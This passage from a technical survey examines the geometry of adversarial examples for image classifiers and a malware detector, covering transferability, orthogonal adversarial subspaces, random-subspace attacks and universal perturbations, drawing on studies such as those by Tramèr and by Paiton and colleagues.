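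The number of directions found depends heavily on the search method. Another of the paper's methods searched only the region around a digit where the network is exactly linear, and required each new perturbation to be orthogonal to the earlier ones. It found 2.58 directions on average for the fully connected source network, of which 0.45 transferred, although it found 47 for the most vulnerable digit. The gradient-aligned method found 17 times as many directions on average.

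Tramèr and colleagues also tested malware detectors on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps, using 1,000 yes-or-no features per app. Each perturbation switched on up to ten features, and no two perturbations shared a feature, so they were orthogonal. The networks had an average of 42 successful perturbations per app, and 22 of these transferred. Flipping ten features at random did not raise the error rate. The researchers did not check that every altered app still worked like the original, and they had selected the 1,000 features for their influence on the classification.

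*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) repeats the figure of about 25 dimensions in a discussion of security testing, without giving the dataset or the perturbation budget. The figure comes from one pair of small networks at a budget of 5, and the convolutional pair at the same budget had about a tenth as many dimensions.

### Why dimension matters for transfer

Tramèr and colleagues argued that subspaces with more dimensions are more likely to intersect, but two subspaces are certain to share a direction only if their dimensions add up to more than that of the whole space. Two 44-dimensional subspaces placed at random in 784 dimensions would normally share only the zero vector. If the adversarial subspaces of two networks overlap, something other than their dimension must be causing it.

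A high count is also useful because it shows how far a perturbation can point away from the gradient and still fool the network. On a flat boundary, any direction whose cosine with the gradient is 0.2 or more can fool a network with 25 adversarial directions. For a network with 100, a cosine of 0.1 is enough. An attacker who has only a substitute network can therefore succeed with a perturbation slightly aligned with the target's gradient, without finding the gradient itself.

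This helps explain why attacks can transfer between networks whose gradients point in very different directions. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compared the gradients of several large image classifiers and found them almost orthogonal, with cosines close to 0 for most images. When the distance to the boundary is a twentieth of the perturbation budget, a cosine of 0.05 between two networks' gradients is enough for an attack to transfer.

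Some alignment is still necessary for transfer. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) controlled it directly by training 16 pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST, pushing the two networks' input gradients to be parallel in eight pairs and perpendicular in the other eight. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and about 17% for the perpendicular ones.

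Networks that nobody has pushed apart tend to have boundaries in similar places. Tramèr and colleagues measured this along the gradient direction for two fully connected networks. The boundary of the source was 1.64 away on average, and the target's boundary differed from it by an average of 0.32. A perturbation of length 5 passes well beyond both. If the target's boundary were flat, parallel to the source's and 0.32 farther out, the formula would give it 6 directions to the source's 9. The gap was also small compared with the boundary distance in random directions and in directions towards other digits, and for most other pairs of models they tried. (An adversarially trained target widened it, but not enough to prevent transfer.)

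The orthogonal directions transfer less reliably than the gradient itself. Between the fully connected networks, 94% of gradient attacks transferred but only 56% of the orthogonal directions did. Between the convolutional networks, 69% and 15% did. The flat-boundary model explains this gap, because a full step along the gradient goes well past the boundary, while steps along a set of as many orthogonal directions as possible barely cross it. If the other network's boundary is slightly farther away or tilted, those steps can fail to reach it.

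Shared training data are one likely source of alignment. Tramèr and colleagues trained classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, then shifted each digit towards the other class by a length of 4 along the line between the average 3 and the average 7, using no information about any classifier. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) proves that when linear classifiers learn from separate samples of the same distribution, there is very probably a direction that fools many of them on many inputs at once. The paper extends this result to a large class of two-layer networks.

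Transfer also depends on whether networks share the same coordinates. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared perturbations of the input image with perturbations of a network's internal activations. When tried on other networks, attacks on the image were about as successful or slightly less successful, while attacks on the activations lost much of their effect. Every network receives the same pixels in the same order, but each arranges its internal activations differently. In the paper's mathematical model, the chance of strong transfer between such unrelated arrangements falls exponentially as the number of activations grows, because more dimensions give two networks more ways to differ.

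### A task on which attacks do not transfer

Tramèr and colleagues constructed an example showing that two accurate but vulnerable classifiers need not share adversarial examples. They started with a linear model and a quadratic one, whose score can also depend on products of pairs of pixels. Both distinguished 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy, and gradient perturbations of length 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

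They then changed the dataset by giving two pixels at the centre of each image positive or negative values. The two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. This is the XOR ("exclusive or") pattern, in which the two pixels together reveal the class but neither reveals it alone. A linear model adds up separate contributions from the pixels, so it can't use the pattern and still has to rely on the shape of the digit. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels together, and the sign of the product gives the class.

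Both models trained on the new images were still vulnerable to small changes, but to different ones. The usual gradient perturbation fooled only the linear model, while changing the signs of the central pixels to reverse the relation between them fooled only the quadratic model. An attacker who wanted to fool both had to combine the two changes.

The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves like it. But it shows that transfer depends on what the two models learned from the data, and that vulnerability alone doesn't guarantee transfer. Transfer can also work from one model to another but not in reverse. Charles and colleagues showed that adversarial directions for their two-layer networks also fool linear classifiers, while those for linear classifiers need not fool the networks.

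### What clipping does to the count

Tramèr and colleagues built orthogonal perturbations for MNIST and then clipped the resulting images to the pixel range from 0 to 1. This creates a problem for their counts, because clipping alters some coordinates of a perturbation but not others and so can change its direction.

Clipping pixels to their valid range can make orthogonal perturbations no longer orthogonal. Suppose two pixels have values 0 and 0.5, and the perturbations are (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0.3), which are orthogonal. The second would take the first pixel to −0.3, so clipping changes that perturbation to (0, 0.3) and reduces the angle between the two from 90° to 45°. Images of digits are especially prone to this because most of their pixels are already at the minimum or maximum value. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are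 exactly 0 or 1.

Paiton and colleagues repeated the construction on 100 MNIST test images and measured the angles between the perturbations after clipping. No pair was still exactly orthogonal. They concluded that the findings of Tramèr and colleagues about dimension and transfer rest on "ill-defined" subspaces. They made the same objection to the 784 random directions that He and colleagues used on MNIST, whose angles after clipping were mostly well below 90°.

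A pair of directions at 89.9° fails a test for exact orthogonality, just as a pair at 45° does. Small departures matter because the lemma depends on exact right angles. If each direction must have a cosine of 0.2 with the gradient, an orthogonal set can contain at most 25 directions. A nearly orthogonal set can be much larger. Each direction can combine a component of 0.2 along the gradient with a remainder perpendicular to it, where the remainders are orthogonal to one another. Each pair of directions then has a cosine of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is an angle of 87.7°. MNIST's input space can hold 783 such remainders, so reducing the angles by little more than 2° raises the limit from 25 to 783. The averages of 44.28 and 24.87 therefore cannot be read as exact dimensions.

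The objection does not undermine the observation that many different perturbations work. The networks misclassified the clipped images, which are valid inputs. Clipping moves each pixel back towards its original value, so it can only shorten a perturbation, and all of the perturbations were still within the budget of 5. However, it is uncertain how different the successful perturbations were from one another after clipping.

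The DREBIN result avoids this problem because its perturbations change separate sets of features. Perturbations with no coordinate in common are orthogonal whatever their values, so the average of 42 successful perturbations counts only orthogonal ones. The problem probably affects the ImageNet counts less than the MNIST counts, because a change of at most 16 brightness levels takes a value out of range only if it was already near a limit. Paiton and colleagues required their search to satisfy both orthogonality and the pixel limits, and they still found dozens of adversarial directions around each CIFAR-10 photograph they tested.

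## Directions in which the boundary is nearest to a test input

The gradient-aligned method spreads its directions evenly around the gradient, so none of them follows the shortest path to the boundary. Paiton and colleagues instead start with the direction from the image to the nearest misclassified point. Each later direction leads to the nearest misclassified point among the directions orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The span of these directions is the nearest-boundary subspace. An earlier version of their paper circulated in 2021 as *The Geometry of Adversarial Subspaces*.

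This definition involves no perturbation budget. The search produces a list of directions and their distances, and the count for any budget is the number of distances within it.

### The search for each direction

An attack that maximises the loss within a fixed budget is a poor way to find the nearest boundary point. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, compared such an attack with a search for the nearest boundary point, using a network that classifies images as ships or planes. For one image, the attack had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and ended 0.494 away, although the boundary was only 0.178 away at one point. Another image was 2.14 from the boundary, so the same attack could only fail, and its failure would not reveal that distance.

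To find each new direction, Paiton and colleagues look for the perturbation δ that minimises

1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖

where L is the cross-entropy loss for the correct class and ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation. The first term is very large while the network is confident of the correct class, and it shrinks as the loss rises, so it pulls the search towards misclassification. The second term pulls it back towards the original image. The weight κ sets the balance between them, and a binary search adjusts it as the program runs.

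The perturbation δ must also meet three conditions: some wrong class must score higher than the correct one, every pixel value of x + δ must lie between 0 and 1, and δ must be orthogonal to every direction already found. The orthogonality condition adds one equation for each earlier direction. The search enforces the pixel limits and orthogonality together, so images don't need clipping afterwards and the directions stay exactly orthogonal.

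Paiton and colleagues solve this problem with Ipopt, a general-purpose interior-point optimiser. An interior-point method keeps each value inside its allowed range by adding a penalty that grows without limit as the value approaches the edge. It then weakens the penalty in stages so the search can move closer to the edge if the best solution lies there.

### Why the distances are upper bounds

If a search finds a misclassified point at a distance of 0.2, the boundary is at most 0.2 away, but the search may have missed a nearer point. Finding the nearest point is a nonconvex problem, so a solver that improves its answer step by step can settle on a point that is nearest only within its own neighbourhood.

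No known method avoids this for large networks. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance of an input is NP-complete, so no fast method can work for every such network unless P equals NP. ReLU networks combine sums and multiplications by constants with a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In practice, different solvers, or the same solver with different settings, can return different distances for the same image. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) therefore run several attacks on each image and keep the shortest distance found.

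The errors have been small where researchers could check them. Marro and Lombardi compared a pool of seven attacks with exact solutions on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and the pool overestimated the distance by 2.04% to 4.65% on average. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ran several solvers, including Ipopt, on the same problem. The solvers almost always found the same point, and the interior-point methods found a closer one for fewer than 5% of images. But their network had only 200 inputs, and neither study required the perturbation to be orthogonal to earlier ones. Paiton and colleagues used a single solver on a harder problem, so their errors could be larger.

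Their procedure is also greedy. At each step it takes the nearest available boundary point, regardless of how that limits later steps, so a different set of 50 orthogonal directions might have a shorter average distance. An error in an early direction also affects later ones, because it changes which directions remain.

### Fifty directions around every photograph

Paiton and colleagues studied two network designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, and trained each one both naturally and adversarially. They chose 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all the networks classified correctly. The search found 50 orthogonal adversarial directions for every image and stopped there to limit computation.

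For the first ten directions, they give the accuracy of the naturally trained network after a move of a set length. These figures start from the network's clean accuracy of 95.25%, and dividing by it gives the number of the 100 images that the network still classified correctly. The rest were misclassified:

| ℓ2 distance moved | 1st direction | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 26 | 17 | 12 |
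| 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 94 | 92 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A perturbation of length 0.25, spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values, changes each by only about one brightness level out of 255. At that length, the network misclassified almost as many images when they were perturbed along the tenth direction as along the first. At 0.5, the limit that Paiton and colleagues used for adversarial training, all ten directions caused misclassification on every image.

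The distance to the boundary rose smoothly from one direction to the next, most steeply over the first few. For the naturally trained network, the perturbations became noticeable to the eye only somewhere beyond the fiftieth direction. The two naturally trained networks gave similar results despite their different designs.

### What a flat boundary would allow

Suppose the only wall of a large hall is five metres to the east. East is the nearest-boundary direction. Directions orthogonal to east, such as north and up, run parallel to the wall and never reach it, so the search ends after one direction. North-east and south-east are also orthogonal to each other, and both reach the wall after about seven metres, so a method that doesn't have to start with the shortest path finds two.

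The same holds in thousands of dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* that the shortest path to a decision boundary meets it at a right angle. If the boundary is flat, every direction orthogonal to that path is parallel to the boundary. When a flat boundary lies at a distance of one fifth of the perturbation budget, there are 25 gradient-aligned directions but only one nearest-boundary direction. A larger budget raises only the number of gradient-aligned directions.

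CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so if the boundaries around an image were all flat, there would be at most nine, one for each wrong class. Each direction that an exact search finds reaches at least one of these boundaries, and all later directions run parallel to that boundary, so they never cross it. The search would therefore find at most nine directions. Since Paiton and colleagues found 50, at least some of the boundaries around these images must bend. This is an inference from their definition, and they do not present it as a result.

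The inference assumes that the search is at least nearly exact. If the first direction is 10° away from the true perpendicular, a direction orthogonal to it can tilt slightly towards the boundary and reach it at almost six times the shortest distance. An inexact search could therefore find extra directions even when the boundary is flat.

The distances in the table can be used to test whether a single flat boundary explains the results, even if the search was somewhat inaccurate. The boundary was more than 0.1 away along the first direction for 54 images and less than 0.25 away along the tenth for 89, so at least 43 images belong to both groups. A flat boundary at a distance of 0.1 can be reached within 0.25 along at most six orthogonal directions, since (0.25/0.1)² = 6.25, but these images had ten. A single flat boundary could account for that only if the search overstated the shortest distance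 by more than a quarter, which is several times the average error that Marro and Lombardi measured.

Several flat boundaries are harder to rule out. By the same Pythagorean argument, an inexact search could find 50 directions if there were nine flat boundaries at equal distances from the image, but the average distance along those directions would have to be at least 2.4 times the shortest. All nine wrong classes would also have to be about equally near the image. It is more plausible that the boundary bends.

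A second direction, at a right angle to the shortest path, reaches the boundary only if the boundary bends towards the image. Suppose the boundary is at distance r from the image and curves around it like part of a circle of radius 2.5r. The second direction then meets the boundary at a distance of 2r, only twice the shortest distance. A tighter curve shortens this distance, and when the radius is r, the image is at the centre of the circle and the boundary is equally close all round. Jetley and colleagues used the same geometry to argue that curvature towards an image limits how far away the boundary can be in that direction. The bend doesn't have to be smooth, since two flat pieces that meet at an angle have the same effect.

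The two step-by-step searches that Tramèr and colleagues tried on MNIST found averages of only 1.00 and 2.58 directions because both left out most of the bending on which later directions depend. The second search could find more than one direction because it only required each perturbation to stay within the budget, so the first perturbation did not have to be perpendicular to the boundary. Paiton and colleagues instead searched the network itself.

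Their result is compatible with that of Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who examined the boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found it almost flat along the large majority of directions. Fifty directions are only 1.6% of the 3,072, so a boundary could bend along all of them and still be almost flat along the rest. The search that found the 50 directions stopped at that number for every image, so the full number could be anywhere from 50 to the thousands.

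### The boundary between the directions

The 50 directions, or axes, show where the boundary is along 50 lines. To locate it between those lines, Paiton and colleagues sampled 100 random directions inside each subspace, from the smallest up to all 50 dimensions. Each sampled direction combined the axes with random positive and negative weights. A binary search then located the boundary along each direction by repeatedly halving the interval containing it.

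For each sample, Paiton and colleagues divided the distance to the farthest boundary point by the length of the longest axis. A ratio of 2 means the boundary somewhere between the axes is twice as far away as it is along the longest one. Distances in the sampled directions increased smoothly with dimension, and their spread grew in proportion. They also drew two-dimensional slices through the farthest points, choosing for each image the subspace with the largest ratio. In most slices the distance changed smoothly between the axes, but in a minority the boundary bulged outwards and was much farther away between the axes than along them.

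They describe the growth in distance as "sub-linear", meaning that doubling the number of dimensions less than doubles the distance. A smooth, slowing rise is expected whether or not the boundary bends, because a flat boundary also produces sub-linear growth in random directions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for a linear classifier in d dimensions, the distance to the boundary along a random line is typically about √d times the shortest distance. The same reasoning applies within a subspace that contains the shortest path, so going from one dimension to 50 would multiply the typical distance by about seven, compared with 50 for linear growth.

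The distances along the axes are better evidence. In the table, the median distance is above 0.1 for the first direction and below 0.25 for the tenth, an increase by a factor of less than 2.5. If the boundary were flat, the distance to it along each of ten gradient-aligned directions would be √10, or about 3.2, times the shortest distance.

A more serious limit is that the measured distances cover only some of the sampled directions. Paiton and colleagues excluded boundary points with any pixel value below 0 or above 1, since these aren't valid images. For the naturally trained network, this left boundary points in as few as 40% of the sampled directions in some subspaces. A flat boundary would cause a similar loss, because half of all random directions never cross it. The finding that the boundary stays close between the axes therefore applies only to directions in which a valid image reaches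 it, which were a minority in some subspaces.

The missing points may still be close. If a pixel is already at its maximum, each axis either lowers it or leaves it unchanged. A random mixture that reverses some of the axes can raise the pixel, which takes the image out of range immediately. An image with many pixels at their limits can therefore lose most of its sampled directions even if the boundary is close. The omissions make the typical distance uncertain and may bias it in either direction.

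The binary search can overstate the distance if a line crosses the boundary several times, because it may find a later crossing instead of the first. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that most straight lines between images in their data crossed the boundary at most once, so this error probably affects few directions.

Random sampling error is negligible compared with the bias from leaving points out, which more samples would not reduce. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the sampling ten times in one image's 50-dimensional subspace, the standard deviation of the average distance was less than 1% of its mean.

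### Fewer directions around handwritten digits

Paiton and colleagues repeated the study with 500 MNIST test images, 50 of each digit. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images. The team trained five networks of each kind from different random starting points, and the numbers varied only slightly between networks.

The distances were also much larger than for the photographs, and fewer directions worked. Moving each digit a distance of 2 along the first direction fooled the naturally trained network on about 98% of the digits. The second direction fooled it on 81%, the third on 51% and the fourth on 27%.

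Paiton and colleagues think the search had difficulty because so many pixels in these images are at or near the limits of their range. A black pixel can only become lighter and a white pixel can only become darker, so if two perturbations both change such a pixel, the product of their changes is positive. For the perturbations to be orthogonal, the products over all pixels must add up to zero. Either the minority of grey pixels must cancel the positive contributions, or the two perturbations must not change any of the same black or white pixels. This leaves less room for orthogonal directions than 784 dimensions would otherwise allow.

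The pixel limits affect the sampling between axes even more. In six-dimensional subspaces, the naturally trained network's boundary was outside the valid pixel range in 90% of the sampled directions. Only one random mixture in 64 gives all six axes a positive weight. The others reverse at least one axis, which can push a black or white pixel out of range. The MNIST results therefore show little about the boundary between the axes.

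These counts of fewer than 30 cannot be compared with the gradient-aligned average of 44.28 on MNIST. Apart from the clipping problem, the two studies used different networks. The methods would also give different counts on the same network, because only the nearest-boundary search relies on the boundary being curved.

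## Random subspaces and subspaces shared by many inputs

Tramèr et al. and Paiton et al. built their subspaces around the image under attack, but an attacker may not be able to tailor the subspace to each image. Confining the attacker to a random subspace tests whether an image's vulnerability depends on a few particular directions, and using one fixed subspace for every image tests whether different images are vulnerable in the same directions. In both cases, the results depend heavily on whether the attacker can still choose a different perturbation within the subspace for each image.

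### The square-root law

Fawzi and colleagues studied what they call semi-random noise, where the subspace is random but the attacker picks the best perturbation inside it. They found that in a random k-dimensional subspace of a D-dimensional input space, the shortest successful perturbation is about √(D/k) times as long as the shortest one in the whole space. Setting k = 1 gives their √D result for a random line.

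For a flat boundary, this follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Let r be the distance to the boundary, and let n be the unit vector along the shortest path to it. A direction whose cosine with n is c reaches the boundary after a distance of r/c, so the attacker wants the direction in the subspace that has the largest cosine with n. This is the direction of n's projection onto the subspace, and its cosine with n equals the length of the projection.

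To find the typical length of the shadow, take D mutually orthogonal directions, the first k of which span the subspace. The squares of n's extents along all D directions add up to 1. Because the subspace is random, no direction is favoured, so each square is 1/D on average and the first k add up to k/D on average. The shadow's length is therefore about √(k/D), and the distance to the boundary within the subspace is about

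r√(D/k)

A CIFAR-10 image has D = 3,072 dimensions. In a random subspace with k = 31, about 1% of the dimensions, the boundary is about ten times as far away as in the whole space (√(3,072/31) ≈ 10). In a random subspace of 768 dimensions, it is twice as far away.

Some random subspaces contain smaller adversarial perturbations than others, but the differences shrink as k grows. With k = 31, the distance typically varies by about 13% either way. For k of at least 250, the bounds Fawzi and colleagues proved imply that the distance to a single flat boundary is between 11% below and 14% above the formula's value, with 90% probability.

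Even when the boundary is ten times farther away in a random subspace, it can still be close. For a typical CIFAR-10 image in the study by Paiton and colleagues, the boundary is little more than 0.1 away, so the law gives a distance of about 1 in a random 31-dimensional subspace. A perturbation of that length changes a typical colour value by about five brightness levels.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on two small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones for ImageNet. They used 1,000 images per network and drew a new random subspace for each image. When the subspace had a quarter of the input's dimensions, the average distance was within 1% of the prediction. At one hundredth of the dimensions, it was 4% to 10% longer than predicted. Individual results varied most on MNIST, where one hundredth of the dimensions is only about eight.

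They also built a subspace from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. It had one dimension for every 228 dimensions of the input space. An imperceptible perturbation made only of these words caused a network to classify a photograph as a pineapple. The law seems to hold approximately for this subspace too, although it was not strictly random.

The proof for curved boundaries requires them to be very nearly flat. When k is one hundredth of D, the radius of curvature must be at least 500 times the distance to the boundary. Real boundaries are unlikely to be this flat in every direction, given the 50 nearby directions that Paiton and colleagues found. The law can still hold, because a random subspace of this size captures on average only 1% of the squared length of any given direction, so it mostly misses a small set of strongly curved directions.

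A single flat boundary can produce this law, just as it can produce a high gradient-aligned count, so success in a random subspace is not evidence of many separate weaknesses. It shows that an attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions can still cause an error with a fairly small perturbation.

### Attacks on a random subset of pixels

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured how often attacks succeed and extended the law to other norms. They attacked a small convolutional network for MNIST, a nine-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. For each image, they picked k of the D pixel values at random and ran a 16-step projected gradient attack that could change only those values. They repeated this over a grid of perturbation budgets and values of k, with 32 of each for MNIST and CIFAR-10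 and eight of each for ImageNet.

The success rate rose with the budget along a similar curve for every k, except that the curve for a smaller k was stretched towards larger budgets. The curves nearly coincided when Godfrey and colleagues plotted them against

ε(k/D)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and p is the norm that limits the perturbation. Under an ℓ2 budget, p and q are both 2, which gives the square-root law again. Under an ℓ∞ budget, q is 1, so the attacker's effective budget shrinks in direct proportion to k. An attacker limited to 1% of the pixel values therefore needs ten times the ℓ2 budget but a hundred times the ℓ∞ budget.

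The difference arises because an ℓ2 attacker who loses most of the pixels can make larger changes to the rest, while an ℓ∞ attacker is already changing every pixel by the maximum. To make up for losing 90% of the values, the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 would have to rise to 80/255. For a loss of 99%, it would have to rise to 800/255, more than three times the entire brightness range.

Godfrey and colleagues derive the formula from a linear classifier with weights w₁, …, w_D. If the attacker may change only the coordinates in a set S, the most that an ℓp budget of ε can shift the score is

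ε (Σ |wᵢ|^q)^(1/q), summed over the coordinates i in S

For p = ∞, this shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the example by Goodfellow and colleagues. A random set of k coordinates contains on average a fraction k/D of the full sum of |wᵢ|^q. Taking the q-th root gives a shift of about (k/D)^(1/q) times the full one, and the attack succeeds if this reduced shift is at least as large as the classifier's score for the image. The result is approximate because the root of an average isn't exactly the average of the roots, but the approximation is good when k is large and no small group of weights dominates the sum.

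In their experiments, success fell significantly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. The formula has no such threshold, because (k/D)^(1/q) falls smoothly. The threshold probably appeared because many of the budgets were much larger than necessary, so the attacker could lose most of the dimensions before the effective budget became too small for a typical image. With a barely sufficient budget, success should fall as soon as the attacker loses any dimensions.

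The formula fails under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. Here q is infinite and 1/q is zero, so k should make no difference. But the best ℓ1 attack on a linear classifier changes only the pixel with the largest weight in the random subset, so its success depends on how large that weight is. Godfrey and colleagues found that k mattered little when the subset was a sizeable share of the pixels, but success dropped for very small subsets. A correction based on the largest of k random weights worked for the smallest subsets but overcorrected for intermediate ones. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the success rate sometimes fell as the budget rose. A larger budget can't make the best attack worse, so the search for attacks was probably failing.

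Attacks restricted to random subsets of pixels can test whether a classifier's vulnerability is spread over many pixels, which attacks in uniformly random subspaces can't. If the vulnerability came from a single pixel, a random 10% of the pixels would include it only one time in ten, and no budget could raise the success rate above 10%. A uniformly random subspace would still contain part of that pixel's direction, and the square-root law would hold as usual. Attacks on random subsets do succeed, so the vulnerability is spread over the pixels. For MNIST under an ℓ2 budget, Godfrey and colleagues tried both kinds of subspace and got similar results.

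They drew a new subspace for each image, so their experiments don't test whether images share vulnerable directions.

### One perturbation for most images

The strictest test of shared directions requires the attacker to use the same perturbation on every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a single perturbation can fool large ImageNet networks on many images. They measured the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes, whether or not the original prediction was right.

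Their algorithm starts with a perturbation of zero and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If the current perturbation already changes the prediction for an image, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it uses DeepFool to find the smallest additional change that takes the perturbed image across the decision boundary, adds that change to the perturbation, and shrinks the result if it exceeds the budget. It repeats this pass through the images until the fooling rate is high enough.

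With 10,000 training images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, the perturbations fooled six networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images. With an ℓ2 budget of 2,000, about 4% of the average image's norm, they fooled the networks on 82.0% to 90.3%. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, still fooled the GoogLeNet network on more than 30% of new images.

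The perturbations also fooled networks they were not computed for. One computed for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on at least 53% of images, and one computed for GoogLeNet fooled them on 39% to 46%.

Each network had more than one universal perturbation. Going through the training images in a different order produced a different perturbation, and among five computed for GoogLeNet, no pair had a cosine above 0.1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained one network further on images altered with ten universal perturbations, then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, then rose to 80.0% after a second round. Training may have helped so little because there are so many different universal perturbations.

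A universal perturbation is far longer than one fitted to a single image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that for most ImageNet images, a random perturbation needs a length of about 20,000 to change the prediction. Dividing by about 388, the square root of the 150,528 input dimensions, gives a shortest distance of around 52. A universal perturbation of length 2,000 is therefore nearly 40 times as long as one typical image requires, but only a tenth as long as a random perturbation. If the boundaries are roughly flat, the universal perturbation must align with a typical image's shortest path about ten times as strongly as a random direction does.

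### Singular vectors of many perturbations

A single direction can partly align with the shortest successful perturbations of most images only if those perturbations have something in common. To look for shared structure, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest successful perturbation for each of many validation images on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network. They scaled these perturbations to length 1, stacked them as the columns of a matrix, and calculated its singular vectors and singular values.

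The first singular vector is the direction that maximizes the sum of its squared cosines with the columns. Each later singular vector maximizes the same sum among directions orthogonal to the earlier ones. Each singular value is the square root of the sum for its vector. For a linear classifier with two classes, all the columns lie along one line, so only one singular value is above zero. The singular values for CaffeNet fell quickly, whereas those for random columns would decline slowly. This suggests that a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space contains most of the shortest paths.

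Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images they hadn't used to compute the span.

| One perturbation of length 2,000 for all images (CaffeNet) | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Random direction in the whole input space | 10% |
| Random direction in the span of the first 100 singular vectors | nearly 38% |
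| Universal perturbation from the algorithm | 85% |

The 38% is high, given that a random vector could cross the boundary at most half the time if each image had only one flat boundary nearby. An ImageNet image may have several boundaries nearby, which could raise that limit.

The comparison is fair because none of the three perturbations depends on the individual image. An attacker who could choose a different perturbation for each image would do well even in a random 100-dimensional subspace. By the square-root law, the distance to the boundary in such a subspace is a tenth of the distance in a single random direction, or about 2,000 for a typical image. A budget of 2,000 should then be enough for roughly half of the images, even though the subspace was chosen without reference to them. When the perturbation can vary by image, a small fixed subspace is evidence of common directions only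 if it works better than a random subspace of the same dimension.

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) shows that if the decision boundary is locally flat, universal perturbations exist whenever the shortest paths to it from different images approximately span a low-dimensional space. It also considers shared directions of curvature as a cause. Other researchers used singular vectors directly as attacks. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) looks for the perturbation that most changes the activations in a network's hidden layers, under a linear approximation, and needs relatively few images to find a good one. In *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples* (2020), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues took the first singular vector of ordinary perturbations for 64 test images, and its fooling rate was comparable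 to that of the best universal attacks at the time.

### Lower bounds on the fooling rate

*Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) proved a lower bound on how often an attacker succeeds within a given subspace, either random or shared by many inputs. The paper aimed to explain why black-box attacks, which use a network's outputs but not its gradients, need surprisingly few queries. One such attack, SimBA, succeeds on more than 98.6% of ImageNet images while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values out of about 150,000.

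Their fooling rate allows a different perturbation for each input. For a classifier with two classes, it is the share of inputs in one class that some perturbation in the subspace, of length at most ε, moves into the other. The bound depends on two quantities. The margin of an input is its score divided by the length of the score's gradient, which equals the boundary distance if the classifier is linear. The alignment α is a length that the gradient direction's shadow on the subspace reaches for all but a fraction δ of inputs. For a linear classifier,

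fooling rate ≥ (share of inputs with margin at most αε) − δ

A random subspace with k = 31 and D = 3,072 has an alignment of at least 0.05 with a probability of about 96%. The average fooling rate is therefore at least the share of inputs whose margin is at most a twentieth of the budget, minus about four percentage points. The square-root law suggests a threshold of a tenth of the budget, twice the guaranteed one.

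For shared subspaces, Dohmatob and colleagues take the top k eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the gradient directions. These correspond to the singular vectors of the stacked perturbations, with gradients in place of shortest paths. Let s be the average squared length of a gradient direction's shadow on their span, which is the sum of the top k eigenvalues. If a fraction δ of the shadows are shorter than α, the average squared length is at most δα² + (1 − δ), because no shadow is longer than 1. Rearranging gives

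δ ≤ (1 − s)/(1 − α²)

If s is 0.9 and α is 0.5, then δ is at most 0.13, so for at least 87% of inputs, the projection of the gradient direction onto the shared subspace is at least half as long as the gradient direction. If the classifier is linear near those inputs, an attacker confined to the shared subspace has to move them at most twice as far as an unrestricted attacker would.

Extending the bounds to nonlinear classifiers requires assuming that the gradient is not too small for most inputs and does not change too much over the distance the attacker moves. One version of the theorem assumes a limit on how fast the gradient can change. This halves the effective value of α, and the bound applies only up to a certain budget. That version doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose gradients change abruptly. A second version assumes only a limit on the total change within a given radius.

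Dohmatob and colleagues proved that the second version applies to sufficiently wide ReLU networks with random weights in every layer but the last, and to two-layer networks whose weights barely move from their random starting values during training. They could not prove it for fully trained networks, but they tested some, including a residual network for CIFAR-10 and a convolutional network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 8. The measured fooling rates were never below the calculated bounds and were often well above them, so a low bound is not evidence that a network is safe.

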